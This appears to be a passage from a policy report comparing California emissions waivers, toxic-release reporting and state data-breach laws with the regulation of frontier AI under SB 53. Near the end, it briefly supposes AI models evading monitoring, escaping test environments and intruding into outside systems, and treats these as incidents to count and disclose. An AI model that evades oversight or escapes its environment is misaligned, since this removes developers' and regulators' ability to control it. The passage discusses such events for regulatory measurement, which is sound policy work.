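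The National Research Council concluded that the success of California's program was the main reason the federal standards for 2004 were stricter than they would otherwise have been. This is an expert judgment, since nobody can observe a United States without California's program, but the evidence for it is unusually strong. EPA cited the state's tests and adopted several of the program's features, including averaging emissions across a company's fleet. It still took about eleven years after the board's 1990 vote for the cleaner cars to reach the whole country.

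### Greenhouse gases and "iterative federalism"

In *Iterative Federalism and Climate Change*, Carlson (2008) calls this arrangement "iterative federalism." Federal law gives one state, or a small group of states, special regulatory power, and the state and federal governments then repeatedly respond to each other's rules. Unlike in Brandeis's laboratory model, where any state may try anything, Congress chooses which states may experiment and limits what they may do.

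California's greenhouse gas standards for cars also became national ones, but with much less evidence from cars in use. A 2002 California law required the Air Resources Board to cut greenhouse gases from cars, and in 2004 the board adopted standards that would start with model year 2009. Other states copied them, and carmakers sued. In 2007, after a trial in which engineers for both sides testified, a federal judge in Vermont found that the carmakers had not proved the standards unachievable.

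EPA refused the waiver in 2008, the only time it has refused one completely. It argued that climate change was a global problem, so California did not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions". A new administration reversed that decision on 8 July 2009, partly because a warmer climate would worsen California's ozone, water shortages and wildfires.

President Barack Obama announced a national program for vehicle emissions in May 2009. California agreed to treat cars that met the federal standards as meeting its own, and the carmakers agreed to drop their lawsuits. The federal rule of 2010 set an average of 250 grams of carbon dioxide per mile for model year 2016, equivalent to 35.5 miles per gallon if carmakers relied on fuel economy alone. A second rule, in 2012, set a target of 163 grams, or 54.5 miles per gallon, by 2025.

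When Obama announced the program, no state had been able to enforce a greenhouse gas limit on cars. California could offer a design, engineering studies and cost forecasts, but no results from a fleet that had complied. The Air Resources Board had forecast that its standards would add roughly $1,000 to the price of a new car by 2016, and EPA's forecast for the national program was about $950. The similarity of the two forecasts is reassuring, but they are weaker evidence than the $120 the board calculated from cars already in production.

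California's legal power probably mattered at least as much as its analysis. Carmakers faced the prospect of one standard in California and the states that followed it, and another elsewhere, so a national rule gave them the single standard they wanted. Supporters of state AI laws should be careful about citing this case as proof that Congress learns from results, because a state can also move the federal government by making federal inaction expensive for companies.

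The process later proved easy to reverse. EPA granted a waiver for another set of California standards in 2013, withdrew parts of it in 2019 and restored them in 2022. After the withdrawal, Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to keep reducing emissions anyway. They had already invested in cleaner cars, and demand for electric ones was growing.

### Who pays, and what happens when the state is wrong

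Carmakers and fuel companies object that California imposes costs on people who cannot vote there. A refiners' trade association told EPA that the electric-car requirement in the 2013 package would cost well over $100 million and buyers nationwide would pay part of it. The association had a commercial interest in high fuel sales, but the state's analysis does have a gap here. The National Research Council found that the Air Resources Board routinely counts only the costs within California, even when other states may adopt its rules, whereas EPA counts costs and benefits for the whole country.

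The board's original electric-car mandate is the clearest example of a costly mistake. It was part of the 1990 program and required that a fixed share of the vehicles each large carmaker sold have no exhaust or evaporative emissions. Only battery cars could qualify at the time.

| Year | What the Air Resources Board decided | Its estimate of the extra cost of an electric car |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2 percent of sales in 1998, 5 percent in 2001, 10 percent in 2003 | $1,350, for the batteries |
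| 1994 | Kept the mandate | $5,000 to $10,000 |
| 1996 | Repealed it for 1998 through 2002 | No new estimate |
| 2000 | Reaffirmed it for 2003 | About $20,000 |
| 2003 | Let large carmakers meet much of it with about 250 fuel-cell cars among them by 2008 | Still not competitive with ordinary cars |

General Motors spent an estimated $1 billion developing zero-emission cars under the mandate. In 2000, the board's own staff complained that its repeated revisions to the mandate had created uncertainty and disrupted the market.

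The National Research Council nevertheless saw the failure as support for treating states as laboratories, because the damage was confined to a small part of the national market. A federal mandate would have spread the mistake to every state. This defense is fair, but it weakens as more states copy California, because a rule that covers 40 percent of new cars is no longer a small trial.

The failed mandate still helped spread cleaner gasoline cars. In return for the 1996 repeal, seven carmakers promised to introduce low-emission gasoline cars nationwide and to put more than 1,800 electric cars on California's roads as a demonstration. The board's pessimism about batteries also proved premature. In 2003 it expected fuel cells to succeed and saw no viable path to a general market for battery cars. By 2022 it was confident enough in electric cars to adopt a rule requiring them to make up 35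 percent of new sales in 2026 and all of them in 2035, targets described in Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025).

The waiver process caused delays. California asked EPA in August 1990 for permission to enforce new rules on diagnostic systems for 1994 models, and EPA did not grant it until October 1996. The National Research Council recommended a quick route for uncontroversial requests and a time limit of two years or less for the rest.

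### Congress ends three of the trials

In February 2025, EPA sent Congress three of California's waivers, covering the 2035 electric-car rule and two sets of standards for trucks. It labeled the waivers "rules" under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets Congress cancel recent federal regulations by a simple majority in each chamber. Most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

For decades EPA had said that a waiver was an order concerning one state and fell outside that law. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on such questions, and the Senate's parliamentarian agreed. The Senate used a procedural step to bypass their advice, and President Trump signed the three resolutions on 12 June 2025. Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief. The electric-car trial ended before its first annual target could produce a result. The 1996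 act also forbids EPA to reissue a canceled rule in substantially the same form without new legislation, so a later administration could not easily restart the trial.

California and ten other states sued the same day. Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States* lists violations of the separation of powers and of the Congressional Review Act itself among their claims. The states may struggle to win. At a February 2026 hearing, the judge said some of their claims faced "a significant challenge" because of an earlier appeals court decision, according to Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al*. The suit was still pending in November.

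EPA used this method again in June 2026, sending Congress four more waivers, including the 2009 waiver for greenhouse gases. This time California won an early victory on 2 September, when Judge Beryl Howell ruled that the waivers were probably not rules. She barred EPA from reclassifying any more waivers and ordered it to restore the four to their earlier status as far as it could.

The administration appealed on 15 September (Shepardson, 2026, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*). In November, Senate Republican leaders asked the appeals court to overturn the ruling, saying Howell had intruded on Congress's power over its own procedures. They had effectively run out of time to use the fast procedure on the four waivers, according to Shepardson (2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*).

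### How far the comparison with AI holds

EPA could use California's results because both governments measured the same gases, such as nitrogen oxides, in the same units and with similar tests. AI developers' danger levels, by contrast, have no common unit.

Even with cars, EPA had to estimate the final benefit. It used models of weather and atmospheric chemistry to predict that Tier 2 would reduce the number of times cities exceeded the ozone limit by a tenth in 2007 and a third in 2030. No comparable model connects a chatbot's score on a biology test, or a count of escapes from test environments, to the probability of a catastrophe. A shared set of tests for AI models would give Congress a measure something like grams of pollution per mile, but not a way to predict harm from it.

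The Air Resources Board employs engineers who fit new catalysts to cars and test them. It committed to reviewing the low-emission program every two years, and it can change a standard by voting in public. Cal OES can pass on what companies tell it, but it can't produce the independent feasibility data that EPA found useful.

The low-emission program produced new evidence because it required something carmakers had not yet done. SB 53 lets developers set their own standards, so it is unlikely to show whether a much safer practice is affordable. A rule requiring developers to detect a high share of a model's attempts to evade monitoring, for example, would be closer to the emissions standards. But like the electric-car mandate, it might require something developers cannot achieve with the available technology.

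Carmakers sold one version of a car in California and another elsewhere, so engineers could compare their costs and emissions. The separate versions also kept a failed California rule from affecting most of the country. AI developers release the same models everywhere, so state AI rules have neither advantage.

### Should one state be exempt from AI preemption?

The White House wants Congress to bar states from regulating AI development. As a compromise, Congress could follow the Clean Air Act and preempt state frontier AI laws but exempt one lead state, whose rules other states could copy exactly. It could use a cutoff date to select that state, as it did in 1967. If the exemption covered any state with a frontier law in force before 1 July 2026, only California would qualify, because New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in 2027.

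This would address the complaint about a patchwork, since developers would face at most two sets of rules. But it would end some state experiments. Illinois could not require audits unless California adopted the same requirement. A federal floor would preserve these experiments but allow more than two standards.

Congress would also have to rewrite the test for a waiver. California could point to Los Angeles smog as an extraordinary local condition, but a catastrophe caused by AI could happen anywhere. If an AI statute kept the requirement for such a condition, a hostile administration could refuse California's request because the problem was not local, the reason EPA gave in 2008. Under a better test, a state would qualify if its rules were at least as protective as the federal ones and developers could comply in time.

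The harder problem is the lead state's power. Since AI developers don't build separate versions for different states, the stricter of the two standards would in practice apply nationwide. That is a good reason to limit the exemption at first to incident reporting, published frameworks and audits, where California could try new duties without deciding which models people in Texas may use.

An exemption would also need protection from the Congressional Review Act, which Congress used against California's waivers in 2025. Congress could write into the statute that a waiver is not a rule under that act. It could still end the experiment, but only by passing an ordinary law.

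## Chemical releases: how state right-to-know laws led to a federal inventory

Congress gave one state a legal role in shaping national car emissions rules, but states influenced national chemical disclosure rules less formally. New Jersey and other states made factories report the toxic chemicals they handled, and in 1986 Congress created a national program, the Toxics Release Inventory. The inventory is a closer precedent for SB 53 than the emissions standards are, because it makes companies disclose what they do without limiting it. Researchers have used its almost forty years of data to test how reliable companies' self-reports are.

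### New Jersey goes first

In the early 1980s, New Jersey's environmental department sent a mandatory questionnaire to about 15,000 industrial plants. The copy reprinted by the National Academies covers about 155 carcinogenic and toxic chemicals. For each chemical, a plant had to report how many pounds it made, brought in, used up and shipped out in a year, and how much escaped through chimneys, leaks, wastewater and waste disposal. Plants could give estimates where testing would be expensive. They could also ask the state to keep trade secrets confidential, but not emissions data. The department planned to compare the answers with death and disease statistics to find groups at higher risk.

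The survey served the state's own research. The New Jersey Legislature's *Worker and Community Right To Know Act* (1983), which became law that August, gave the public a right to such information too. Employers had to report the toxic substances they used, stored or released. *Overview of the Implementation of a Statewide Worker and Community Right-to-Know Act* (1986) explains that these reports also went to local emergency crews and county health departments. More than 30 states and scores of counties passed right-to-know laws before Congress did.

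At least one person, Congressman James Florio, connects New Jersey's law directly to the federal one. The index to *Public Hearing before Senate Energy and Environment Committee on Senate Bill 1670* (1982) lists him as the first witness on the state bill. He later wrote the federal law with Senator Frank Lautenberg, also of New Jersey, according to the two men's own *Air Toxic Report* (1989).

### What the Bhopal disaster added

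In December 1984, gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Nine months later, a leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 150 people for medical treatment. Wolf (1996), in *Fear and Loathing about the Public Right to Know*, names the state and local right-to-know movement as one influence on Congress, but says Bhopal finally pushed Congress to act. Congress was already working on a bill to revise Superfund, the law on cleaning up toxic waste, and attached the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act to it. President Ronald Reagan signed the bill on 17 October 1986, although his EPA had opposed the right-to-know provisions.

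Bhopal explains why the law passed when it did better than it explains what the law requires. As expected after a sudden leak, much of the act covers emergency planning and immediate accident reporting. But the inventory covers routine releases, most of them legal, and an annual total of those would not have warned anyone in Bhopal.

*Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) describes the inventory as a last-minute addition that few people noticed, and credits three senators, Robert Stafford, Lautenberg and Lloyd Bentsen, with most of the negotiating. Two researchers working with the environmental group INFORM explained to congressional staff why the public needed the data, and a Senate aide, Ronald Outen, championed covering routine releases. Most environmental groups took little interest because disclosure seemed weak compared with pollution limits backed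 by penalties.

The federal drafters probably borrowed a good deal from the states. New Jersey's questionnaire already collected figures in pounds per year by plant, chemical and route into the environment, the inventory's basic structure. But the resemblance does not prove copying, and several people who shaped the federal text had no obvious tie to New Jersey. The state could mainly offer evidence that such reporting was workable, since it had already designed a form and sent it to thousands of plants. It had little chance to show that publishing the answers reduced pollution, because its 1983 law was only three years old when Congress acted. Without a disaster, Congress might have left the idea to the states for much longer.

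### How the inventory works

The original rules applied to manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees that made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or used more than 10,000 pounds of one in another way, such as for cleaning. Congress phased in the 25,000-pound threshold, starting at 75,000 pounds, so the largest plants had to learn the system first.

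A plant that passes a threshold for a chemical files a form on it with both EPA and its state by 1 July of the following year. The plant reports how many pounds it released into the air, water and ground, and how many it sent elsewhere. Wolf notes that these figures are estimates, not measurements. EPA must put them in a public database, plant by plant. A company can keep a chemical's name secret if it justifies the claim to EPA, but it must still name the chemical's general class.

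More than 19,000 plants met the first deadline in 1988, and the first national report came out in June 1989, according to EPA's *History of the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Program*. By 2010 the agency was publishing data in the same month companies filed it. Cal OES, by comparison, will summarize a year of AI incidents without naming any company.

Congress let EPA change the chemicals, thresholds and industries covered without a new statute, which is roughly the power ARI wants for a federal AI regulator. EPA expanded the list from about 320 chemicals to more than 600 in 1994 and added mines and power generators in 1997. States continued to influence the list through petitions. EPA added chemicals in 1993 in response to a petition from the governor of New York and an environmental group, and twelve more in 2022 in response to one from the Toxics Use Reduction Institute, a Massachusetts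 body. EPA also loosened the rules in 2006 by letting more plants file a shorter, less detailed form, but Congress restored the fuller requirements in 2009.

### The recorded fall in releases

Reported releases of the chemicals listed throughout the period fell by 46 percent from 1988 to 1999. Graham and Miller calculate that releases dropped by an average of 7 percent a year until 1993 and by 2 percent a year for the next five years. EPA officials told them that companies had made the cheap changes first, and that a booming economy then made further cuts harder.

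Disclosure seems to have put pressure on companies. In 1998 the advocacy group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website that let people enter a zip code, see which local plants released the most, and send a ready-made fax to a company's president. Scorecard could do this only because the inventory identified each plant. The head of the chemical manufacturers' trade association promptly warned its members that they would have to cut releases further.

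But the 46 percent does not measure what disclosure achieved. The inventory has no national figures from before it began, and it covered every state at once, so there is no group of states without it to compare against. Releases also fell for other reasons. The Clean Air Act of 1990 brought new controls on toxic air emissions, the category that fell most steadily. Three pulp and paper mills accounted for 40 percent of the reduction in releases to surface water. One closed, one cut production because demand was weak, and one installed equipment under a legal settlement with EPA.

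Manufacturers recycle or treat most of the toxic waste they generate. The amount they generated rose by 5 percent between 1991 and 1999, but their output rose by 48 percent, so waste per unit of output fell by about 29 percent. Environmentalists and manufacturers could fairly disagree about whether that was a failure to reduce waste or progress.

The chlorine industry provides direct evidence against a strong effect. Stavins and Miller, in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, report on research that followed chlorine plants from 1976 to 2001, as the industry moved toward a cleaner production method. Plants that had to report to the inventory were no more likely than others to adopt the cleaner method, and those with older technology were no more likely to close. Regulation of the industries that bought chlorine had more influence, because it reduced demand and pushed the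 dirtier plants to shut down.

### Checking the reports against the air

Companies calculate their own releases, so a reported drop could come from a new way of estimating them. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reported air emissions with readings from EPA's pollution monitors, which measure how much of a chemical is in the air. It found that large drops in reported emissions did not always come with similar drops in the monitor readings.

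A mismatch at one monitor can have an innocent explanation, such as wind or another source nearby, so De Marchi and Hamilton also looked at the first digits of the reported numbers. In many collections of real measurements, about 30 percent of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 percent begin with a 9, a pattern called Benford's law. People who invent or guess figures tend not to reproduce it. If a chemical's monitor readings followed this kind of pattern, the company reports should have followed it too, but the reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not.

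This suggests that plants were reporting those two chemicals inaccurately, but it can't identify which plants or prove that anybody lied, since careless rounding also distorts first digits. Reporting may have improved since then. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) applied the same kind of digit test to lead and found evidence that the reports had become more accurate.

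### How a threshold can create a false decline

Even honest reports can mislead if small users don't have to file. For a plant that cleans metal parts with a solvent, the reporting threshold is 10,000 pounds used a year. If half the solvent evaporates, a plant just under the threshold could release almost 5,000 pounds a year without reporting it.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
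| Solvent the plant uses | 10,200 lb | 9,900 lb | −3% |
| Solvent that escapes | 5,100 lb | 4,950 lb | −3% |
| Release in the public inventory | 5,100 lb | 0 lb | −100% |

The plant has broken no rule, and its neighbors breathe almost the same air as before. If a county has ten such plants and two of them drop below the threshold while the rest change nothing, the county's recorded releases fall by 20 percent, while its actual releases fall by 0.6 percent. Those two plants will also rank as the cleanest of the ten.

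The federal data cannot show how often this happens, because plants report how much of a chemical they release but not how much they use. It is possible to tell in Massachusetts, where the Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 requires both figures. The state also asks, but does not require, plants that stop reporting a chemical to explain why. Plants gave a reason in about a third of cases during the 1990s, and two thirds of those reasons were that the plant still used the chemical but in amounts below the threshold.

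Lori Bennear, an economist at Duke University, used these records to estimate the size of the error. She first predicted the reason for the plants that had not answered, relying largely on how close each had been to the threshold. She then calculated the decline in releases under different assumptions about what those plants went on releasing. For releases at the plants' own sites between 1990 and 1999, the results were:

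| Assumption about chemicals that fell below the threshold | Decline in releases |
|---|---|
| Releases stopped completely, as the public totals imply | 76% |
| Releases kept falling at the average rate | 68% |
| Releases stayed at the last reported level | 43% |

Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, concludes that the thresholds could account for up to 40 percent of the recorded decline in Massachusetts. This upper bound is fairly extreme because it assumes that a plant which had been cutting its use never cut its releases again. Under the middle assumption, the thresholds explain only about a tenth of the decline. If the calculation includes only plants that explicitly reported dropping below the threshold, the upper bound falls to 17 percent. Releases in Massachusetts clearly fell, but nobody can say precisely by how much.

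Rankings are distorted more than trends. Bennear sorted plants into four groups by their reported releases and found that up to 45 percent of them could be in the wrong group. The plants that looked cleanest were the most likely to be misplaced.

Her percentages may not apply elsewhere, because plants in Massachusetts released far less on average than plants in other states and so were probably closer to the threshold. When EPA cut the federal threshold for lead to 100 pounds in 2001, the number of plants reporting it rose from 1,997 to 8,444. The plants that had not reported the year before accounted for only about 8 percent of the new total for lead. The old threshold had therefore left out most of the plants but little of the lead. That omission hardly affects a national trend, but it matters a great deal to people who live near those plants.

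SB 53's reporting threshold depends mostly on whether somebody was hurt, so an AI developer's duty to report can depend on luck. A chemical plant, by contrast, knows how much solvent it bought and can tell in advance whether it will have to report.

### A state experiment with a comparison group

The national inventory made it possible to measure the effect of some state laws. In the 1990s, fourteen states began requiring plants to study how they used toxic chemicals, write a plan with their own goals for reducing the risk, and report their progress. Each plant could decide how much to cut and how. Bennear calls this approach management-based regulation.

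Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants inside and outside those states. She compared how their releases changed over time, allowing for differences between the plants, other regulations, and how much each state's residents cared about the environment. Plants under the planning laws reduced their releases by 30 percent more than other plants, according to Stavins and Miller, and were more likely to change their processes to produce less waste. Bennear also checked whether plants reported fewer chemicals, which would have suggested that they were slipping below the thresholds.

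States that passed planning laws may have differed from the others in ways Bennear could not measure, and she had to rely on the plants' own figures. Still, her study is much better evidence than a national total before and after a law. Plants in other states gave her a comparison group, which the AI laws lack, and every plant filed the same federal form, so she could compare their releases in pounds.

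The result helps the case for SB 53, which closely resembles these state laws. Both make companies write their own plans, and critics of self-written AI frameworks have to explain why such plans seem to have reduced pollution. Stavins and Miller offer a partial explanation with a model, which suggests that these laws work best where planning reduces the risk and are most useful where officials can observe the planning more easily than the risk itself. The second condition fits frontier AI well, but nobody has shown that the first one does. A plant manager who studies a process may find waste that costs money, and so has a reason to act on the plan, whereas a developer that studies its models may find a danger that is expensive to fix.

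### Proposition 65 and the warning label

In 1986, California voters approved Proposition 65, which requires a different kind of disclosure. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, businesses must warn people before exposing them to listed chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. The warning can go on a product or a wall. It doesn't have to say how much of the chemical is present, and businesses don't file yearly figures with the state.

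The best argument for Proposition 65 is that some companies would rather change a product than label it. After a lawsuit under the law, the makers of Liquid Paper removed trichloroethylene, a suspected carcinogen, from their correction fluid. In 2008 several large producers of potato chips and fries settled a state lawsuit by agreeing to reduce acrylamide, a chemical that forms when starchy food gets very hot. A company that sells one recipe nationwide will usually change it for everyone, so people in other states benefit too. Enforcement also doesn't depend on the state's budget, because private citizens can sue and keep a quarter of any penalty.

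The same incentives lead to too many warnings. A sign costs almost nothing and a lawsuit can cost a great deal, so a business that is unsure whether it needs a sign has good reason to post one. Californians now see warnings in parking garages, hotels and restaurants, and have little way of knowing which risks are serious. In 2018 a judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn customers about acrylamide, but the state exempted coffee the following year because it did not consider the cancer risk significant.

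The reformulated products show that a label requirement can change what companies sell. But because the warnings don't include quantities, nobody can estimate Proposition 65's effect as Bennear did for the planning laws, or total the exposure it has prevented. A mandatory warning that an AI model might contribute to a catastrophe would have the same defect. Every developer could attach one to every model, so readers couldn't tell which models were more dangerous.

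### What AI disclosure could copy

The inventory's most useful feature is that it records releases in pounds, which lets researchers compare plants and add up a state's total. Pounds are a crude measure of danger, though, since a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another. EPA later built a model that adjusts for toxicity and for how many people live nearby. AI regulators could similarly start by counting a few well-defined events, such as a model leaving its test environment or getting into an outside system, and decide later how to weight them.

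They would also need to know how much work each company's models do, just as Massachusetts needed to know how much solvent its plants used. If one developer reports 12 escapes in 2 million hours of work by AI agents and another reports 6 in 300,000 hours, the second reported half as many escapes but more than three times the rate.

Publishing the figures for each company would let outsiders put pressure on the worst performers, as Scorecard did. Security is an objection to naming companies, because a detailed account of how a model escaped could help somebody repeat it, a risk that publishing the weight of a solvent release doesn't carry. But the inventory lets a company withhold the name of a trade-secret chemical while still publishing the quantity. An AI law could likewise make each developer's counts public and keep the technical descriptions confidential.

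Those counts would need an outside check, and AI has no equivalent of EPA's air monitors. The nearest substitutes are the logs of organizations that AI models have attacked and the findings of independent testers. If outsiders documented 20 intrusions in a year and 12 of them appeared in developers' reports, officials would know that the reports had missed at least eight. Massachusetts's practice of asking plants why they stopped reporting would also be easy to copy. A developer that reported ten escapes one year and none the next could say whether it had fixed the problem, retired the model or changed its definition of an escape.

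The federal act let states require more than it did. Massachusetts did so three years later, and researchers used the extra data to find out how much distortion the national thresholds could cause. A federal AI law that barred states from requiring more disclosure than it did would prevent that kind of check.

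## Data breaches and privacy: state laws without a general federal successor

California has required companies to disclose data breaches since 2003, and every other state has followed. Congress still has not passed a general breach law, although it created the chemical inventory only three years after New Jersey passed its right-to-know law. Researchers have measured the effects of the state breach laws using a comparison group, which the inventory never had. The state laws are the closest precedent for SB 53's incident reports because they make a company reveal a failure that outsiders might never have noticed.

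### California's breach law and the ChoicePoint case

In April 2002, a hacker got into a California payroll system that held the names, Social Security numbers and salaries of more than 260,000 state employees. InformationWeek reported that two months passed before the employees found out. Governor Gray Davis signed SB 1386 that September, and it took effect on 1 July 2003.

California's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) requires any business that operates in the state to tell Californians if an unauthorized person has acquired, or is reasonably believed to have acquired, their unencrypted personal information. Personal information means a name together with a Social Security number, a driver's license number, or an account number with its access code. The business must give notice "in the most expedient time possible", though it can wait if the police say that notice would impede an investigation.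 The duty applies even if nobody has lost money, whereas three of SB 53's four kinds of incident require somebody to come to harm.

The Investment Company Institute (2002), which represents mutual funds, told the bill's author that the bill would "neither reduce nor prevent identity theft" and would cost Californians millions of dollars a year. Critics of disclosure laws seldom make predictions that researchers can test so directly.

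The law's first big success involved ChoicePoint, a Georgia company that sold personal records to insurers, other businesses and governments. In October 2004, the company discovered that it had sold records to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. It waited more than three months before notifying between 30,000 and 35,000 Californians, the only people any state's law required it to tell. Attorneys general from 19 states then pressed it to notify everyone else, and the total came to about 145,000. The head of California's privacy office said people knew of the breach only because of the state's law, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005).

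ACLU's *The ChoicePoint ID Theft Case* points out that even that total included only records the thieves had accessed after 1 July 2003, when the law took effect. The company had apparently told nobody about a 2002 fraud involving at least 7,000 records. The FTC later put the number of people affected at more than 163,000. The company paid $10 million in penalties and $5 million in redress, and agreed to outside security audits every other year until 2026. SB 1386 required no audits, but the privacy law site TeachPrivacy argues that the settlement might not have been possible without the disclosure.

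SB 53 has no comparable public success from its first year. SB 1386 has a lower reporting threshold, and its notices go to thousands of people, any of whom can call a reporter, whereas SB 53's confidential reports go to one agency.

Georgia legislators proposed a similar law within days of ChoicePoint's announcement, and by April 2005 Pew counted 26 states considering one. Eight state laws took effect in 2005 and 19 in 2006. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Alabama Governor Signs Data Breach Notification Law* (2018) reports that Alabama became the fiftieth and last state to enact one. The states that moved in 2005 and 2006 did so because they had seen California's law expose a scandal, though they had no measurement of whether it reduced identity theft.

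### Measuring the effect on identity theft

States adopted their laws at different times, so researchers could compare states with a law to those without one yet. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

In an earlier version of the paper, which put the reduction at 5.7 percent, Romanosky and colleagues counted the identity-theft complaints that people in each state sent to the FTC in every half-year from 2002 to 2009, for a total of 800 observations. They compared each state's complaints before and after its law, and subtracted the change that all states shared in the same half-year. For example, if complaints rose by 10 percent in a state with a new law and by 17 percent in states without one, the law's estimated effect would be a reduction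 of about 6 percent. They also allowed for income, unemployment, population, other credit laws, and complaints about other kinds of fraud.

This design could give misleading results if states passed laws because identity theft was already getting worse there. Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that badly affected states moved sooner or faster. The time between a bill's filing and its taking effect ranged from about ten weeks to 30 months, mostly because of legislative calendars. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced the California bill, attributed its passage partly to "a spelling error".

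The estimate is fairly fragile. HP Labs' *Data Breach Disclosure Laws Are Not so Effective in Reducing Identity Theft* (2008) quotes the first draft of the same study, which found no statistically significant effect. With more years of data the effect became significant, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.7 to 9.8 percent. When the researchers used complaints per 100,000 people instead of the logarithm of total complaints, the reduction was only about 4 percent and marginally significant. They also found that stricter laws were no more effective than weaker ones at reducing identity theft.

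Complaints are also an imperfect measure of crime. A breach notice might prompt more people to complain, which would hide some of the benefit, though the result held when the researchers accounted for newspaper coverage of identity theft. Laws in one state could also protect people in another, as happened with ChoicePoint, which would make the estimate too low.

The researchers, however, describe their result as a fall in identity theft caused by breaches, but their data covered identity theft of every kind. By their own account, at most 35 percent of known cases came from corporate breaches. If the laws reduced only those cases, they would have to reduce them by at least 17 percent to lower the total by 6 percent. That is a large effect to expect, given that 44 percent of identity-theft victims in one survey had ignored the notification letters.

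The dollar value of the reduction is even less certain. Romanosky and colleagues multiply 5.7 percent by about 239,000 complaints a year and an average theft of $6,383, which comes to $87 million. But victims themselves lost only $422 on average, which would put the saving at less than $6 million. If the laws helped all 8.9 million victims a survey estimated for 2005, and not only those who complained to the FTC, the saving is more than $3 billion. Accepting the 5.7 percent estimate therefore doesn't settle whether the laws were worth their cost.

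### Later estimates disagree

Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, used data up to 2020 and a method called synthetic control. For each state that adopted a provision, Kesari combined states without it into a weighted average that had closely matched the adopting state's complaint rate in earlier years. The gap that opened up afterward is the estimated effect. This made it possible to test individual provisions:

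| What the state law required | Estimated change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Notify the people affected (the basic duty) | −5.6% |
| Notify a state regulator as well | −9.6% |
| Notify credit reporting agencies as well | −7.7% |
| Notify people within a fixed time limit | −9.3% |
| Let consumers sue | −3.4% |
| Disclose the theft of encrypted data if the thief can unlock it | −11.5% |
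| Disclose even breaches that the company considers low-risk | +4.9% |

The finding that notifying regulators helped is encouraging for SB 53, which relies on reports to a state agency. But Kesari cannot tell why it helped, and attorneys general have investigative powers that Cal OES lacks.

The increase under laws with no low-risk exception is a reason for caution about requiring AI developers to report every near miss. Kesari's explanation is that states with the exception usually make a company investigate before using it, which may improve the company's security. An AI law could copy this by excusing a developer from reporting a minor event only if the developer investigates it, records why it was minor, and gives the state that record.

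Kesari had to exclude California's 2003 law because there was too little data from before it, and the last states to adopt laws because hardly any states without one were left for comparison. This method therefore cannot evaluate the first law, which the other states copied. California could avoid the same lack of earlier data on AI by collecting counts of near misses before it changes its definition of an incident.

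By contrast, *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023), by Brad Greenwood and Paul Vaaler, found no reduction in the number or size of breaches and no later reduction in misuse of the data. The breach count is hard to interpret because companies can keep breaches secret before a state has a law. If a law prevents one breach and exposes another, the count stays the same. The result on misuse is harder to explain away. A 2016 study by Richard Sullivan and Jesse Leigh Maniff, which Kesari discusses, agreed that notifying regulators helped but found that time limits and encryption rules made identity theft worse. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the effectiveness of these laws "far from settled".

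Researchers also draw opposite lessons for Congress. Greenwood and Vaaler suggest that inconsistent state standards may be why the laws failed, and that a national law might succeed. Kesari replies that a federal copy of the basic duty would add nothing, since every state already has it, and might stop states from finding something better.

Neither study's method would work for frontier AI, because there would be no unaffected states to compare against. There may also be too little data to measure an effect. The FTC received about 240,000 identity-theft complaints a year, enough to detect a change of a few percent, but a handful of AI developers may report only a few incidents.

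### Why Congress passed no general breach law

Congress had an early chance to pass a national law in 2005, when it held at least four hearings on breaches and identity theft. One House bill, the Data Accountability and Trust Act, would have required notice only if there was "a significant risk of identity theft". According to TeachPrivacy, it would have overridden stronger state laws and apparently let the company that lost the data judge the risk. Kesari reports that proposals for a general law also failed in 2011 and 2014.

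The states' success probably made a federal bargain harder. At the start of 2005, a basic federal law would have given new rights to people in 49 states, so consumer advocates had a reason to accept a weak bill. By the end of 2009 only five states had no law, and after 2018 every state had one. A basic federal law would then have given consumers nothing new, while preemption would have taken away stronger state protections. Businesses had little reason to support a federal law that did not override state laws.

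The same worry came up after a 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax exposed the data of nearly 148 million Americans. Congress considered a national right to freeze one's credit file, and consumer groups feared it would displace states' free or automatic freezes.

The patchwork also became bearable for companies. State deadlines vary, and most fixed limits are 45, 60 or 90 days, but a company can meet them all by following the shortest. Claims Journal's *44 State AGs Settle with ChoicePoint Over Information Privacy Breach* (2007) reports that ChoicePoint used California's law as a guide for its notices nationwide.

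### Federal rules for particular sectors

Congress and federal agencies have adopted breach rules for particular sectors. A 2009 law required health care organizations to notify patients and the federal health department, which publishes the names of organizations whose breaches affect 500 or more people. In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission required publicly traded companies to disclose serious cybersecurity incidents to investors. Kesari says the few federal provisions largely copied state ones, so state experience had some influence.

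The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is mainly a national security law. Companies will have to report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), not to consumers, within 72 hours of a substantial incident and within 24 hours of a ransom payment.

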